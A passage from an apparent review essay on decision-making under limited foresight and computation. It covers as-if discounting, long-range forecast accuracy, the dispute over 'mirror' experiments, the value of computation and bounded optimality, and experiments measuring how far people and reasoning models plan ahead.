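| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The event worth 3 seems less valuable the further away it is, as it would to an impatient agent. The event worth 0.5 seems more valuable with distance, which ordinary discounting would not produce. The event worth −1, which the agent should avoid, looks attractive once it is more than ten periods away.

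If m is zero, the average estimate is D(t) · u, and a researcher who fitted a discounting model to the agent's choices would conclude that the agent was impatient. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting. They think m is often close to zero, because good and bad events are both common and even a pleasant event usually means giving up something else. That is plausible for many choices, but the resemblance to impatience depends on m being close to zero.

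The shape of the discount curve also depends on how the noise grows. If each period adds the same amount of variance, the as-if discounting is hyperbolic. It is exponential only if the variance grows exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a "heroic" assumption. That assumption may be more plausible for the weather, where small errors grow roughly exponentially at first.

This agent is right to shrink the signal, because taking every signal at face value would produce larger errors on average. But shrinking it can still lead to a bad choice. In one of their examples, a driver sees a pothole far ahead and would lose 2 by avoiding it or 4 by hitting it. Most potholes cause a loss of about 1, and this one is hard to see. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 9, the signal gets a weight of one tenth. On average, the driver therefore expects to lose only 1.3 by hitting the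 pothole, so he carries on and loses 4.

Jiang's planners and the driver both have information about distant events that is too poor to rely on fully. They do better by giving it less weight, and they would act more patiently with more information. But a lower discount factor reduces all later rewards towards zero, whereas shrinkage moves each estimate towards what is normal for events of that kind.

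### Why the agent changes its mind but doesn't bind itself

Suppose a is still 0.1, m is zero, and the agent must choose between a reward worth 10 and another worth 15 that comes ten periods later. When the earlier reward is 20 periods away, the agent values it at 10/3, or about 3.3, on average. It values the later one at 15/4, or about 3.8, so it more often prefers to wait. When the earlier reward is available immediately, the agent sees its full value of 10 but values the later one at only 15/2, or 7.5, on average, so it usually takes the 10.

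A person who discounts hyperbolically and knows it can foresee that they will wrongly prefer the earlier reward when the time comes, so they might pay now to lock in the later one. Gabaix and Laibson's agent instead expects its later self to have the same values and better information, so it would rather leave the choice open.

In this example the agent would have done better to lock in the 15, but it can't know that in advance. Sometimes the later reward will turn out to be worth less than it seemed, and then the agent will benefit from being able to change its mind. If its beliefs about how values vary are correct, waiting for better information can't make it worse off on average.

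People rarely pay to restrict their own choices. Some hire personal trainers or use apps that block distracting websites, but Gabaix and Laibson note that few people do, and that experiments find little willingness to pay for commitment. This fits their model, but it fits equally well with the view that people discount hyperbolically and don't realize they will change their minds.

A better test is whether the same individual is patient about familiar things and impatient about unfamiliar ones. Gabaix and Laibson describe an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the same delays were part of a foraging task. A fixed taste for early rewards can't easily explain that difference. Their other evidence is that people with higher IQ scores tend to choose more patiently. This is weaker,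 because intelligent people might simply care more about later rewards.

### How quickly forecasts get worse

The model assumes that forecasts become less accurate with distance. This is hard to test because few people have recorded long-range forecasts in a form that can be scored. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) used forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and, in 1997, which borders would change. The researchers chose slow-changing topics to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

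Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy fell faster with distance on topics where expertise hadn't helped with the shorter forecasts either. In Tetlock's earlier project, where most forecasts looked one to five years ahead, accuracy also fell with distance, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the subject. So a single value of *a* won't describe even one forecaster, who might look far-sighted about nuclear weapons and short-sighted about borders.

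This is modest evidence. Tetlock and colleagues list small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and rushed forecasters among the study's weaknesses. Some things are also predictable decades ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

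Distance matters less when comparing forecasts of different events. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analyzed predictions from two public forecasting websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook. On both sites, forecasts of the same event were more accurate when people made them closer to the date. But questions about the distant future weren't clearly harder than questions about the near future. One likely reason is that people choose what to ask, and may avoid distant questions that seem hopeless. So when an agent compares two plans, the nearer outcome isn't always easier to predict.

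A simulated world avoids the problem, because researchers can ask the same kinds of question at every distance. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested language models this way and found that events further in the future were harder to predict. The nine models it examined most closely made almost no mistakes about the current state of the simulation, so misreading the situation wasn't the main cause of their forecasting errors. Their average squared error on yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. The worst of them did worse than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25.

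Gabaix and Laibson expect more intelligent agents to have less forecasting noise, and so to show less as-if discounting. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) contradicts part of this account. It had 28 language models predict the range of values for quantities such as territory and population in a simulated world. More capable models did better at the shortest distance but worse at the longest. They extended trends further upward, so they missed by more when growth turned into collapse.

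These errors also have a consistent direction, unlike those the model assumes. Tetlock and colleagues describe another error of this kind. If a war has a 1% chance of starting each year, and each year is independent, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Adding up the yearly chances gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. Earlier research found that people tend to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates.

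Suppose a household faces a 1% risk of flooding every year and assumes the risk over thirty years is about the same. The true figure is 26%. Because of this arithmetic mistake, the household may refuse to pay for flood defences, which makes it look as if it doesn't care about the future. Shrinkage won't correct the mistake, because the estimate is wrong in the same direction every time.

### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

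Arithmetic alone can produce the whole hyperbolic pattern. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) asked 500 people to value payments such as "$50 in 12 months" and payments such as "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4%. Participants knew that any bonus from a shrunk payment would arrive immediately. The researchers call the shrunk payments atemporal mirrors because they require the same calculation as discounting but involve no waiting.

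Every shrunk payment has a correct value. After 12 shrinkings, $50 becomes $30.64, and after 84 it becomes $1.62. But participants valued payments too low after a few shrinkings and far too high after many. When the researchers treated each shrinking as a month, participants' apparent yearly impatience fell by 4.8 percentage points for each additional year, compared with 5.6 points for real delays. These figures use only the task each person did first, which was the shrinking task for 246 people and the delay task for 254.

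People who undervalued a mirror also tended to undervalue the matching delayed payment, with a correlation of 0.34 after controlling for the length of the delay. That is high for this field, where few things predict how people choose between earlier and later rewards.

Enke and colleagues then fitted a standard model of present bias to the mirror choices. The model assumes that people discount exponentially and also multiply the value of everything that isn't immediate by an extra factor, β. A β of 1 means no present bias. The estimate from the mirror choices was 0.85, which economists would normally take as strong evidence that people overvalue the present, even though participants had nothing to wait for.

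Three other groups made choices involving real or hypothetical delays:

| Group | People | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical money | 645 | Whether unsure or inconsistent people were more hyperbolic |
| Food delivery vouchers | 500 | The same, with real rewards |
| Amounts or dates written as sums | 302 | Whether harder arithmetic made people more hyperbolic |

The answer was yes each time. In the group with hypothetical money, Enke and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their valuations and repeated some questions to check whether their answers changed. Impatience fell as the delay grew, but only 10% as strongly in choices that showed no doubt or inconsistency as in the rest. The experiment with harder arithmetic also gave people a 25-second limit, so either the sums or the time pressure could have caused the change.

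Some present bias remained. Moving both payments several months into the future made people slightly more patient, as it would if they gave special weight to getting something today. The mirrors showed the opposite effect, so mistakes of this kind don't explain it. People probably do have some real taste for immediate rewards, but it is much smaller than the shape of the discount curve suggests.

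These results support the general idea behind as-if discounting better than they support Gabaix and Laibson's version. Valuing a mirror doesn't require imagining a future event, so blurred foresight can't be the cause. The difficulty is in combining an amount with a number of steps. The errors also don't always look like impatience. Unsure participants were less patient than confident ones over short delays but more patient over long ones.

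### The dispute over mirrors

Oprea had earlier used mirrors to study risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, of which, for example, 10 contained $25 and the rest were empty. In the lottery version, they would get the contents of one random box. In the mirror version, they would get the average of all the boxes, which was $2.50 in this example. With the lotteries, people overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, as prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risky choice, predicts. They made much the same errors with the mirrors, which involved no risk.

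Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalyzed the data in 2025 and argued that most participants had been confused. On his blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 75% of them got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who got every question right, the median person valued the mirrors correctly but valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. He also found that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

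Simonsohn attributes the pattern to careless people, who tend to answer near the middle of the scale. Such answers are too high for something worth $2.50 and too low for something worth $22.50, so explaining the pattern requires no theory of risk or complexity. Carelessness would also make the two tasks correlate, because someone who answers carelessly in one will probably do so in the other.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that the critics changed two things at once, dropping everyone who made a mistake in the questions and switching from the mean to the median. With the mean, the errors in the mirrors and their correlation with the lotteries both remain, even among people who answered every question correctly. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that mistakes on the mirror questions fell by more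 than half as participants went through them. He also denies claiming that lotteries and mirrors are the same.

Oprea's defence of the correlation is reasonable, but the mean is weak evidence, because if a few careless people remain in the sample, their answers will move it in the direction Simonsohn describes. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* attributes the errors to the method of asking for valuations. In its test, 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25, and these people produced most of the errors.

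The point about careless answers applies directly to time. Suppose three quarters of participants value shrunk payments perfectly and the rest answer at random, which averages out at half the original amount:

| Shrinkings | Correct share of the payment | Average answer | Apparent yearly impatience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| 12 | 61% | 58% | 42% |
| 84 | 3% | 15% | 24% |

The correct yearly figure is 39% in every row, so a minority of random answers is enough to create a steep hyperbolic curve. Those answers could also explain some of the 0.34 correlation.

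But random answers are mistakes too, so this doesn't rescue the view that hyperbolic choices reveal a hyperbolic taste. That view depends on whether ordinary experiments on delay contain as many such mistakes, and the evidence on time differs from the evidence on risk. In the risk experiment, the people who best understood the task still followed prospect theory when they valued lotteries. In the time experiments, most of the hyperbolic pattern disappeared among people who were sure of their answers and gave them consistently. That comparison used ordinary delayed payments, so it holds even if the mirrors confused everyone.

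### Trying to make people more patient

If people choose impatiently because they foresee the future poorly, helping them foresee it should make them more patient. Gabaix and Laibson collect several studies in which it did. Liebman and Luttmer told older American workers how much their state pension would grow if they retired later, and the share still working a year later rose by four percentage points. Imas and colleagues found that people chose more patiently when given an hour to think before dividing a task between now and later. Other researchers made people more patient by training them to picture their future in detail.

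The pension study shows that people act differently when they learn something new about a later payoff, which almost any theory would predict. The hour of thinking is more interesting because it added no outside information. How long an agent should think is a separate problem, since thinking takes time and effort.

A smaller intervention seems to have little effect. Aliaev and Kiss (2025), in *A One-Sentence Nudge Against Present Focus*, offered 210 students in Budapest a series of choices between 10,000 forints (about €25) immediately and a larger amount in two weeks. For about half of them, the instructions included the sentence "Think carefully about all the possibilities that money would provide you." These students accepted smaller premiums for waiting, but the difference was 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations and could easily have been chance. The experiment could reliably detect only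 effects of about 0.39 standard deviations or more, so it can't rule out a smaller one.

It was also a weak test of whether better foresight increases patience. Most students can already imagine what they would do with €25 in two weeks, and the sentence could just as well make them think about spending the money today. 43 of the 210 students refused to wait for any of the amounts, including one that was 20% higher, which is equivalent to turning down a yearly return of more than 11,000%. Noise in their estimates of what the money will be worth in two weeks can hardly explain this. Aliaev and Kiss suggest that some students weren't paying attention, or had decided always to take the money now.

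## Deciding how far to think ahead

An agent that spent an hour thinking about every choice would have little time left to act, so it has to decide when more thinking is worthwhile. The value of computation is how much one more piece of thinking is expected to improve the agent's choice, minus the value of what the agent gives up to do it. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) traces the idea to Howard's work on how much someone should pay for information. Russell and Wefald later applied it to thinking, where the information comes from the agent's own calculations and the agent usually gives up time to get it.

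### What one more thought is worth

Take the agent that had to choose between plans A and B. It scored both futures at 14, which gave A a rating of 26 and B a rating of 20. Suppose it can now study B's future more closely, and expects to find that the continuation value is either 4 or 24, with equal odds. If it is 4, B totals 10 and the agent sticks with A, which it rates at 26. If it is 24, B totals 30 and the agent switches. The average of 26 and 30 is 28, which is 2 more than the agent expects without thinking. So the thinking pays if it costs less than 2. In general:

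value of computation = E[rating of the best option after thinking] − rating of the best option now − cost

Thinking is useful only if it might change the agent's choice. If the agent expected B's continuation value to be 9 or 19, B would total 15 or 25. The agent would choose A either way, so even a very brief look at B would waste computation.

The agent has to work all this out from its own scores, which in this case are wrong. A is actually worth 22 and B is worth 30, so studying B would gain the agent 8 rather than 2. If the time spent studying lowered the outcome's value by 5, the agent would decline to study B and end up 3 worse off than if it had. An agent that underestimates how wrong its scores might be will also stop too soon, because it will see little chance of changing its mind.

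Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, turned this into a rule for growing a search tree. Their planner works through some steps explicitly and then uses habit, meaning the average reward it has received from similar positions in the past, as its heuristic score. Suppose one path is rated g below the best one, and further thinking will move its rating up or down by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The expected improvement, before subtracting the cost, is:

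σ · φ(g/σ) − g · Φ(−g/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. The formula gives:

| How much the rating may move (σ) | Path level with the best | 6 behind | 12 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 3.4 |

Plan B was 6 behind and could move by 10 in either direction. With those numbers, the formula gives 1.7, close to the 2 from the simpler calculation. Thinking is most valuable when the options are close in value and the agent is very unsure about them.

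The planner calculates this for every path in its tree, extends the path with the highest value by one step, and repeats until no extension is worth the reward given up to make it. That reward is the time the extension takes multiplied by the average reward the agent earns per unit of time. An agent therefore thinks less in a rich environment, where it could earn more in the same time. Discounting also helps end the search, because the habit score counts for less with every extra step, so each extension has less uncertainty left to remove.

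In a simulation, the planner started in the middle of a 7 × 7 grid and received a penalty for every move until it reached the goal in one corner. With no experience of the grid, it searched almost evenly in all directions. After it had sampled ten random walks from each square, it searched mostly towards the goal. So the heuristic scores both rated the squares at the edge of the tree and steered the search. If the scores are badly wrong, the planner may never search the squares that would have corrected them.

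### Thinking about thinking

Computer scientists use the term "metareasoning" for reasoning about one's own reasoning. The rule above uses a one-step approximation, which values each piece of thinking as if the agent had to choose immediately afterwards. This can make the agent stop thinking too early.

Suppose a closer look at either plan would show a continuation value of 9 or 19, with equal odds, and each look subtracts 0.25 from the agent's payoff. As before, looking at B alone can't change the choice. Looking at A alone can't either, because A would total 21 or 31 and B is still rated at 20. An agent using the one-step rule therefore assigns both looks a value of zero and stops. But if it looked at A first, and then at B only if A turned out to be worth 21, it would end up with a plan worth 27 on average instead of 26, and the looks would subtract an average of 0.375. Short-sighted planners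 make the same kind of mistake in Hassoon and Dredze's microscope problem.

To avoid the mistake entirely, the agent would have to consider every sequence of thoughts, everything each thought might reveal, and what it would think about next. Ten thoughts can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, even if the agent is choosing between only two plans. Sezener cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that, for a general class of problems, finding the best way to think is computationally harder than solving the original problem.

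Deciding how long to think also leads to a regress. If that decision takes effort, the agent should first decide whether the effort is worthwhile, which takes effort too. Sezener points out that an agent with perfect metareasoning would often do worse than one with none, because it would reach the same answer after more computation. A little metareasoning can still help. Hay and colleagues added a one-step calculation to Monte Carlo tree search, used it only to decide which first move to simulate next, and got better results than the standard method.

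Another weakness of the one-step rule is that an option's value depends on how much thinking the agent will do later. A chess player short of time might sensibly avoid a complicated position that they would welcome with an hour on the clock. Sezener defines two values for each option, one for an agent that will do no more thinking and one for an agent that can think forever. Real agents are somewhere in between. In tests on artificial decision trees and the board puzzle peg solitaire, search programs built on these values did better than most of the other programs tested when all ran the same number of simulations.

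### Judging programs instead of single decisions

Russell and Subramanian blame the regress on judging each decision separately. In 1971, I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise its expected utility after allowing for the utility lost by deliberating. A chess program with a time limit on each move would then have to examine whichever positions lead it to the best move before time runs out, but choosing those positions could take far longer than the limit. Good suggested a fairly simple rule for chess that was nearly practical but far from optimal. Russell and Subramanian argue that such a rule is hard to justify if the only question is how to think about the current move.

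Their alternative is bounded optimality. Take a machine M, the set L_M of all programs that can run on it, and the environments it will face. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in L_M would achieve more, on average, when M runs it in those environments. The time a program spends deciding how to think already counts as part of its running time, so it needs no separate justification. Some program can also always meet this standard, since a finite L_M must contain at least one best program.

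For example, suppose thinking raises the payoff of half of an agent's choices by 4 and does nothing for the rest. The effort of thinking subtracts 1 from the payoff, and finding out in advance whether thinking will help subtracts 0.75.

| Program | Average gain per choice |
|---|---|
| Never thinks | 0 |
| Always thinks | 1 |
| Checks first, then thinks only if it will help | 0.75 |

The best of these programs always thinks, even though thinking is pointless half the time. Someone who saw it think when this was pointless might call it irrational, but a program that avoided the waste by checking first would earn less overall. If each check reduced its earnings by only 0.25, the program that checks first would gain 1.25 per choice and would be the best.

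Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if neither did. When players with unlimited computation play a known number of rounds, the only stable outcome is constant betrayal. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman showing that players with limited memory can settle on an almost entirely cooperative strategy.

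A designer still has to find the best program, which may be very hard, but can spend months on it once and then have the program make decisions for years. Russell and Subramanian found the best programs for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail sorter. They also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, based on how computer scientists compare the efficiency of algorithms. For people, evolution and learning would have to find the program, and neither is certain to have found the best one.

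A bounded-optimal program only has to do well on average across the environments it was designed for, so it may follow a rule that usually works even if that rule sometimes leads it to choose a very bad plan.

### How far ahead people look

Psychologists have turned these ideas into a method called resource-rational analysis. They work out what someone making the best use of limited time and effort would do, then compare this with what people do. Researchers can't directly observe how far ahead a person is thinking, so most infer it by finding the artificial planner whose choices are most like the person's.

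In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (2015), Snider, Lee and colleagues tested six people, including two of the study's authors. A triangular grid of disks scrolled down a touchscreen, and participants had to touch one disk in each row, choosing each time between the two disks just above the last one. Larger disks earned more points. The researchers compared the participants' scores with those of planners that looked a fixed number of rows ahead and replanned after a fixed number of touches.

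When the disks moved slowly, people scored about as well as a planner that looked four rows ahead and replanned after every touch. At three times the speed, they matched one that looked two rows ahead. When the researchers compared individual touches instead of total scores, the difference was smaller, with estimates of 3.3 rows at the slow speed and 2.8 at the fast speed. By both measures, people looked less far ahead when they had less time, as the value of computation predicts.

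Snider and colleagues also conclude that people traded depth against how often they replanned. At the slow speed, people's scores fitted a depth of four, but fitted a depth of five equally well if the planner kept to each plan for several touches. This is weak evidence of a trade, because a planner that replans less often needs more depth to earn the same score. One person's score will therefore fit both descriptions even if that person never changed strategy. In the analysis of individual touches, replanning at every touch fitted best.

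People also had little reason in this task to look as far ahead as they could. A planner that always looked five rows ahead, or to the end if that was closer, earned 90% of the possible points. A planner using the best mixture of depths looked only one to three rows ahead for the first five moves and earned 93%. One using the worst mixture made four of its eleven moves at random and still earned 86%.

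Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, designed problems that required planning to a particular depth. People had 60 seconds to draw a path through a grid on their phones, trying to collect every gem without visiting any point twice. In some problems they could go to the nearest gem each time. In others this led to a dead end, so they had to plan for up to eight gems at once. The researchers recruited 160 people and analysed the 65 who attempted at least 80 of the 90 problems.

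The researchers compared how many gems each person collected before first turning back with the results of eight planners, which looked from one to eight gems ahead. Whatever depth a problem required, the planner that looked exactly that far ahead was most often the best match. People seemed to plan as far as each problem required and no further, although nobody had told them how far that was.

The evidence that people adjust their depth to the problem became weaker when the researchers let the planners make occasional random moves, which matched people's behaviour better. Adjusting the depth still beat seven of the eight fixed depths, but it did no better than always looking eight gems ahead. So some people may have looked as far as they could every time and made more mistakes on the harder problems. If people do adjust their depth, the study doesn't show how. They might judge the difficulty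 at a glance, or start with a short plan and extend it until it works.

They also preferred points with many connections to other well-connected points, even when these weren't on the shortest route. This heuristic is sensible for someone who can't check the whole path, because it leaves more routes available. Shannon's chess formula similarly gave higher scores to positions with more available moves.

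### Expertise and depth

Experienced players might look further ahead because practice makes looking ahead easier. But practice should also improve their heuristic scores, which leaves them less to gain from searching. So we can't predict from the value of computation alone that experts search more deeply. They should do so only if practice reduces the effort of looking ahead faster than it reduces the benefit.

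Eluchans and colleagues cite a large study of game players in which planning depth rose with expertise and then levelled off. The ceiling was close to what classic studies had found for top chess players, who looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average and 6.8 to 9.1 at most. But these figures depend heavily on the method, since another study put the average for chess grandmasters at 13.8 moves.

Researchers have studied how far people think ahead in a version of four-in-a-row played on a four-by-nine board. The game is easy to learn, but *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* puts the number of unfinished positions at about 1.2 × 10^16. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a model of people who had played for hours. On average, the model extends its search tree 636 times before it moves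 and looks about five moves ahead. People reasoning about a game they have never played appear to use a much quicker and shallower process.

Another method, a task called Mouselab-MDP that Callaway and colleagues devised, hides the payoffs along each path until the participant clicks on them. The clicks show what each person considered, in what order, and when they stopped. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* lists 79 strategies, which researchers identified by going through the clicks from a three-step task one sequence at a time. People evidently don't all plan in the same way. The method's drawbacks are that clicking for information isn't the same as thinking about information already in view, and that charging for clicks makes the effort of planning much more obvious than it usually is.

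### Branches that people ignore

People can also save effort by ignoring parts of the tree. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied this with 46 volunteers, who moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. Every move won or lost a known amount, and the volunteers had to plan sequences of two to eight moves that earned as much as possible. A few moves caused a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on the volunteer's group. The largest gain was always 140, and it sometimes came right after a large loss.

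In the group that could lose 140, there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the large loss, so people could ignore everything beyond that loss without lowering their total. In the other groups, ignoring what came after a large loss led to a lower total. Someone who refuses to lose 70 may miss the gain of 140 that follows, and so give up a net gain of 70.

The researchers compared several models of how people chose:

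- **Full lookahead.** People consider every sequence to the end. This model correctly predicted 77% of choices.
- **General stopping.** People may stop looking at any step, with the same probability each time. This did better.
- **Pruning.** People are more likely to stop after a large loss than after any other move. This did better again.
- **Pruning with learned attraction.** People also favour boxes that have tended to pay well, even when too few moves remain to collect the payoff. This did best and predicted 91% of choices.

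For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, didn't explain this. People treated large losses as about 1.4 times as important as gains of the same size, but adding this to the best model didn't improve it enough to justify the extra complexity.

Huys and colleagues think that pruning is a reflex, because people did it about as much when it cost them money as when it didn't. Sezener and colleagues explore another explanation, based on the value of computation. A path that starts with a large loss is already far behind the others, so studying it further is less likely to change the choice. If this explains pruning, people should prune less when the loss is 70 than when it is 140. Huys and colleagues found no such difference, which favours the reflex explanation,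 but with only 15 or 16 people in each group, they could easily have missed one.

People also pruned less in easy problems. In the group that could lose 70, they accepted an immediate loss to reach the gain behind it when only three moves remained, but tended to avoid the loss when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. The best model reproduced this pattern with fixed chances of stopping. So although the pattern looks like a sensible response to a harder problem, it doesn't show that people were weighing whether thinking further was worth the effort.

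Snider and colleagues found no pruning in their disk task. People took account of nearly every disk size instead of just chasing large disks or avoiding small ones. The researchers suggest this was because people could see the rewards and didn't have to remember them. The task also had no disks that took points away, though people lost points when they missed a disk, so it hardly tested whether people stop thinking about a path that begins with a loss.

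Other branches are worth ignoring because they are unlikely. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025) had 57 young adults and 50 older adults play a game in which they flew a spaceship between planets for three moves, gaining or losing fuel on each move. They could move reliably to the next planet or try to jump to a more distant one. In calm conditions, a jump reached its target 90% of the time and landed on each of the target's two neighbours 5% of the time. Among asteroids, it reached its target 50% of the time and landed on each neighbour 25% of the time.

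Considering every outcome means following four branches at each step, or 64 paths over three steps, while assuming that every jump succeeds leaves only 8. In simulations, this shortcut performed as well as the full calculation in calm conditions and 89% as well among asteroids. Models with the shortcut also fitted both age groups better than models with the full calculation.

People used the same shortcut in both conditions, though it hurt their results only among asteroids. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much effort it would have taken to consider the extra branches. People also seemed to undervalue jumps. In the researchers' preferred model, the average young adult treated a 90% chance of 100 points as worth 75, and the average older adult as worth only 36. Undervaluing jumps saves no effort and leads to worse choices, so it falls short of the best use of limited resources. However,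 the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the shortcut, because a model with the shortcut alone did about as well after allowing for the number of parameters.

Older adults also planned fewer steps ahead, about 1.5 compared with 2.2 for young adults. That might be reasonable if planning takes them more effort. Sass and colleagues found that people with better spatial working memory performed better, but they didn't directly measure how much effort planning took. Without that, it is hard to tell whether someone stopped planning at the right time or too early, because a researcher can make almost any depth look optimal by assuming that planning takes a suitable amount of effort.

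### Planning in a noisy world

A better test is to change how much planning is worth and see whether people respond. Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, did this in three online experiments, each with 100 people. Participants went down a branching tree of treasure chests, choosing left or right at each row. Every chest had a label from 1 to 9 that showed its points. Each experiment made the tree unpredictable in a different way:

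| Experiment | What could happen | Chance of it happening |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A chest ignored its label and paid a random number of points | 0% to 100% |
| Volatility | A chest further down got a new label after each move | 0% to 100% |
| Controllability | The game reversed the participant's choice of left or right | 0% to 50% |

In all three experiments, people spent less time on their first choice as the noise increased. According to the fitted trends, they took about 37% to 47% less time at the highest level of noise than with none. Sass and colleagues' participants also took less time to plan when there were asteroids, though they looked almost as many steps ahead.

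This fits the value of computation only because thinking couldn't remove this kind of noise. Nobody can work out what a random chest contains. If people had been unsure about something they could work out, more uncertainty would have made thinking more valuable, as in the table above. Lei and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why uncertainty makes people plan more in some studies and less in others.

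In the models that best explained people's choices, people looked a limited number of steps ahead and treated every label as certain despite the noise. As the noise increased, people's choices depended less on which side looked better, but people didn't look fewer steps ahead.

Ignoring the noise in the reliability experiment doesn't lower the expected score. If a share q of the chests pay a random number of points, with an average of 5, a chest labelled x is worth (1 − q)x + 5q on average. All the paths are equally long, so the path with the highest total on its labels is still the best on average unless every chest is random. The noise only shrinks the differences between paths, so when half the chests are random, a path that looks 8 points better is only 4 points better on average.

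So even people who calculated the averages perfectly would have become less sensitive to the labels, and the drop in sensitivity doesn't by itself show that people were saving effort. Their shorter thinking times are better evidence of that. When Lei and colleagues simulated a planner that balanced points against effort, its sensitivity fell with noise, like people's, but they didn't show that people reduced their effort by the right amount.

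People clearly did more than they needed to when every chest was random. The labels were then unrelated to the points, so the best policy was to choose without looking at them, but people's choices still depended on them to some extent. Reading the labels may have become a habit by then, or perhaps some people didn't fully believe the instructions.

Machines can also plan well by treating a noisy world as certain, provided they replan. Lei and colleagues describe FF-Replan, a program that plans as if each action will have its most likely outcome, and makes a new plan if something else happens. It beat its competitors in an international contest for planning under uncertainty.

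### How people and reasoning models use extra time

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can measure how long they work on a problem. Earlier research found that they tend to write more on problems that take people longer. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) asked whether people and models also spend extra time on a given problem in the same way.

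Wang reanalysed published data on six models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The main comparison used 400 visual puzzles that people had attempted a total of 4,091 times. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. As expected, the models wrote more on the puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were modest, at 0.16 to 0.30.

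Among attempts at the same puzzle, however, people took about 27% longer when they succeeded than when they failed, whereas the models wrote about 26% more when they failed. Some people seem to have given up early, while others kept going until they found the answer. The number of changes they made to the grid accounts for about half of the extra time on successful attempts, which supports this explanation. The models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually", even after Wang adjusted for length.

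The results were similar for a set of questions about everyday physical and social situations, although the human difference was small enough to be chance. They were less clear for a logic task about how things relate to one another. People and models both took longer on successful attempts when Wang analysed them separately, but they differed again when Wang analysed them together on the problems they shared. Each model had made only five to eight errors, which is too few to settle the matter.

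An agent has to decide whether to continue before it knows whether it will succeed, so a long attempt that fails may still have been a reasonable choice. Some of the people who stopped early might have solved the puzzle with more effort. Stopping earlier therefore doesn't show that people are better than models at judging when to quit. A person who keeps working also loses time and gets tired, while a model may have learned in training to write at length whether or not this improves its answer.

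The data can't show how any one person or model decides when to stop, because they don't identify which attempts came from the same person, and each model tried each problem only once. The models also date from 2025 and include none of the leading companies' closed models, so newer systems may behave differently.

Wang proposes testing this more directly by running the same model on the same problem many times with different limits on how much it can write. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, writing at length helps on average, even though some long attempts fail. If accuracy levels off while the model keeps writing, the extra computation is no longer improving its answers.

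## How people imagine and rate distant outcomes

Shannon's chess program could score a position by counting pieces when it stopped looking ahead. A person imagining life ten years after a move abroad has nothing as easy to count, because that life will consist of thousands of ordinary days, many of them spent with people they haven't met yet.

Psychologists have proposed that people may judge a distant outcome by answering an easier question instead, by how they feel when they picture the outcome, or by looking mainly at whatever sets it apart from the alternative. People may also think of distant events in more general terms than near ones, though the evidence for this has become much weaker since 2025.

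### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, used the term attribute substitution for their proposal that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing. The target attribute is what the person means to judge, and the heuristic attribute is what they judge instead. When someone rates a plan, the target is the continuation value, and the answer to the easier question becomes the heuristic score.

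A student trying to judge how good forty years as a surgeon would be might instead judge how much they admire surgeons. Admiration is somewhat relevant, but it stays the same whether the job involves two night shifts a month or ten.

In Kahneman and Frederick's account, substitution happens when the target is hard to assess, a related attribute comes to mind easily, and the person doesn't use slower, more deliberate reasoning to reject the answer. They may therefore not realize that their score is rough. Shannon knew his weights were guesses and could have changed them, but a student who thinks they have judged the career itself will see little reason to investigate further and will stop thinking too soon.

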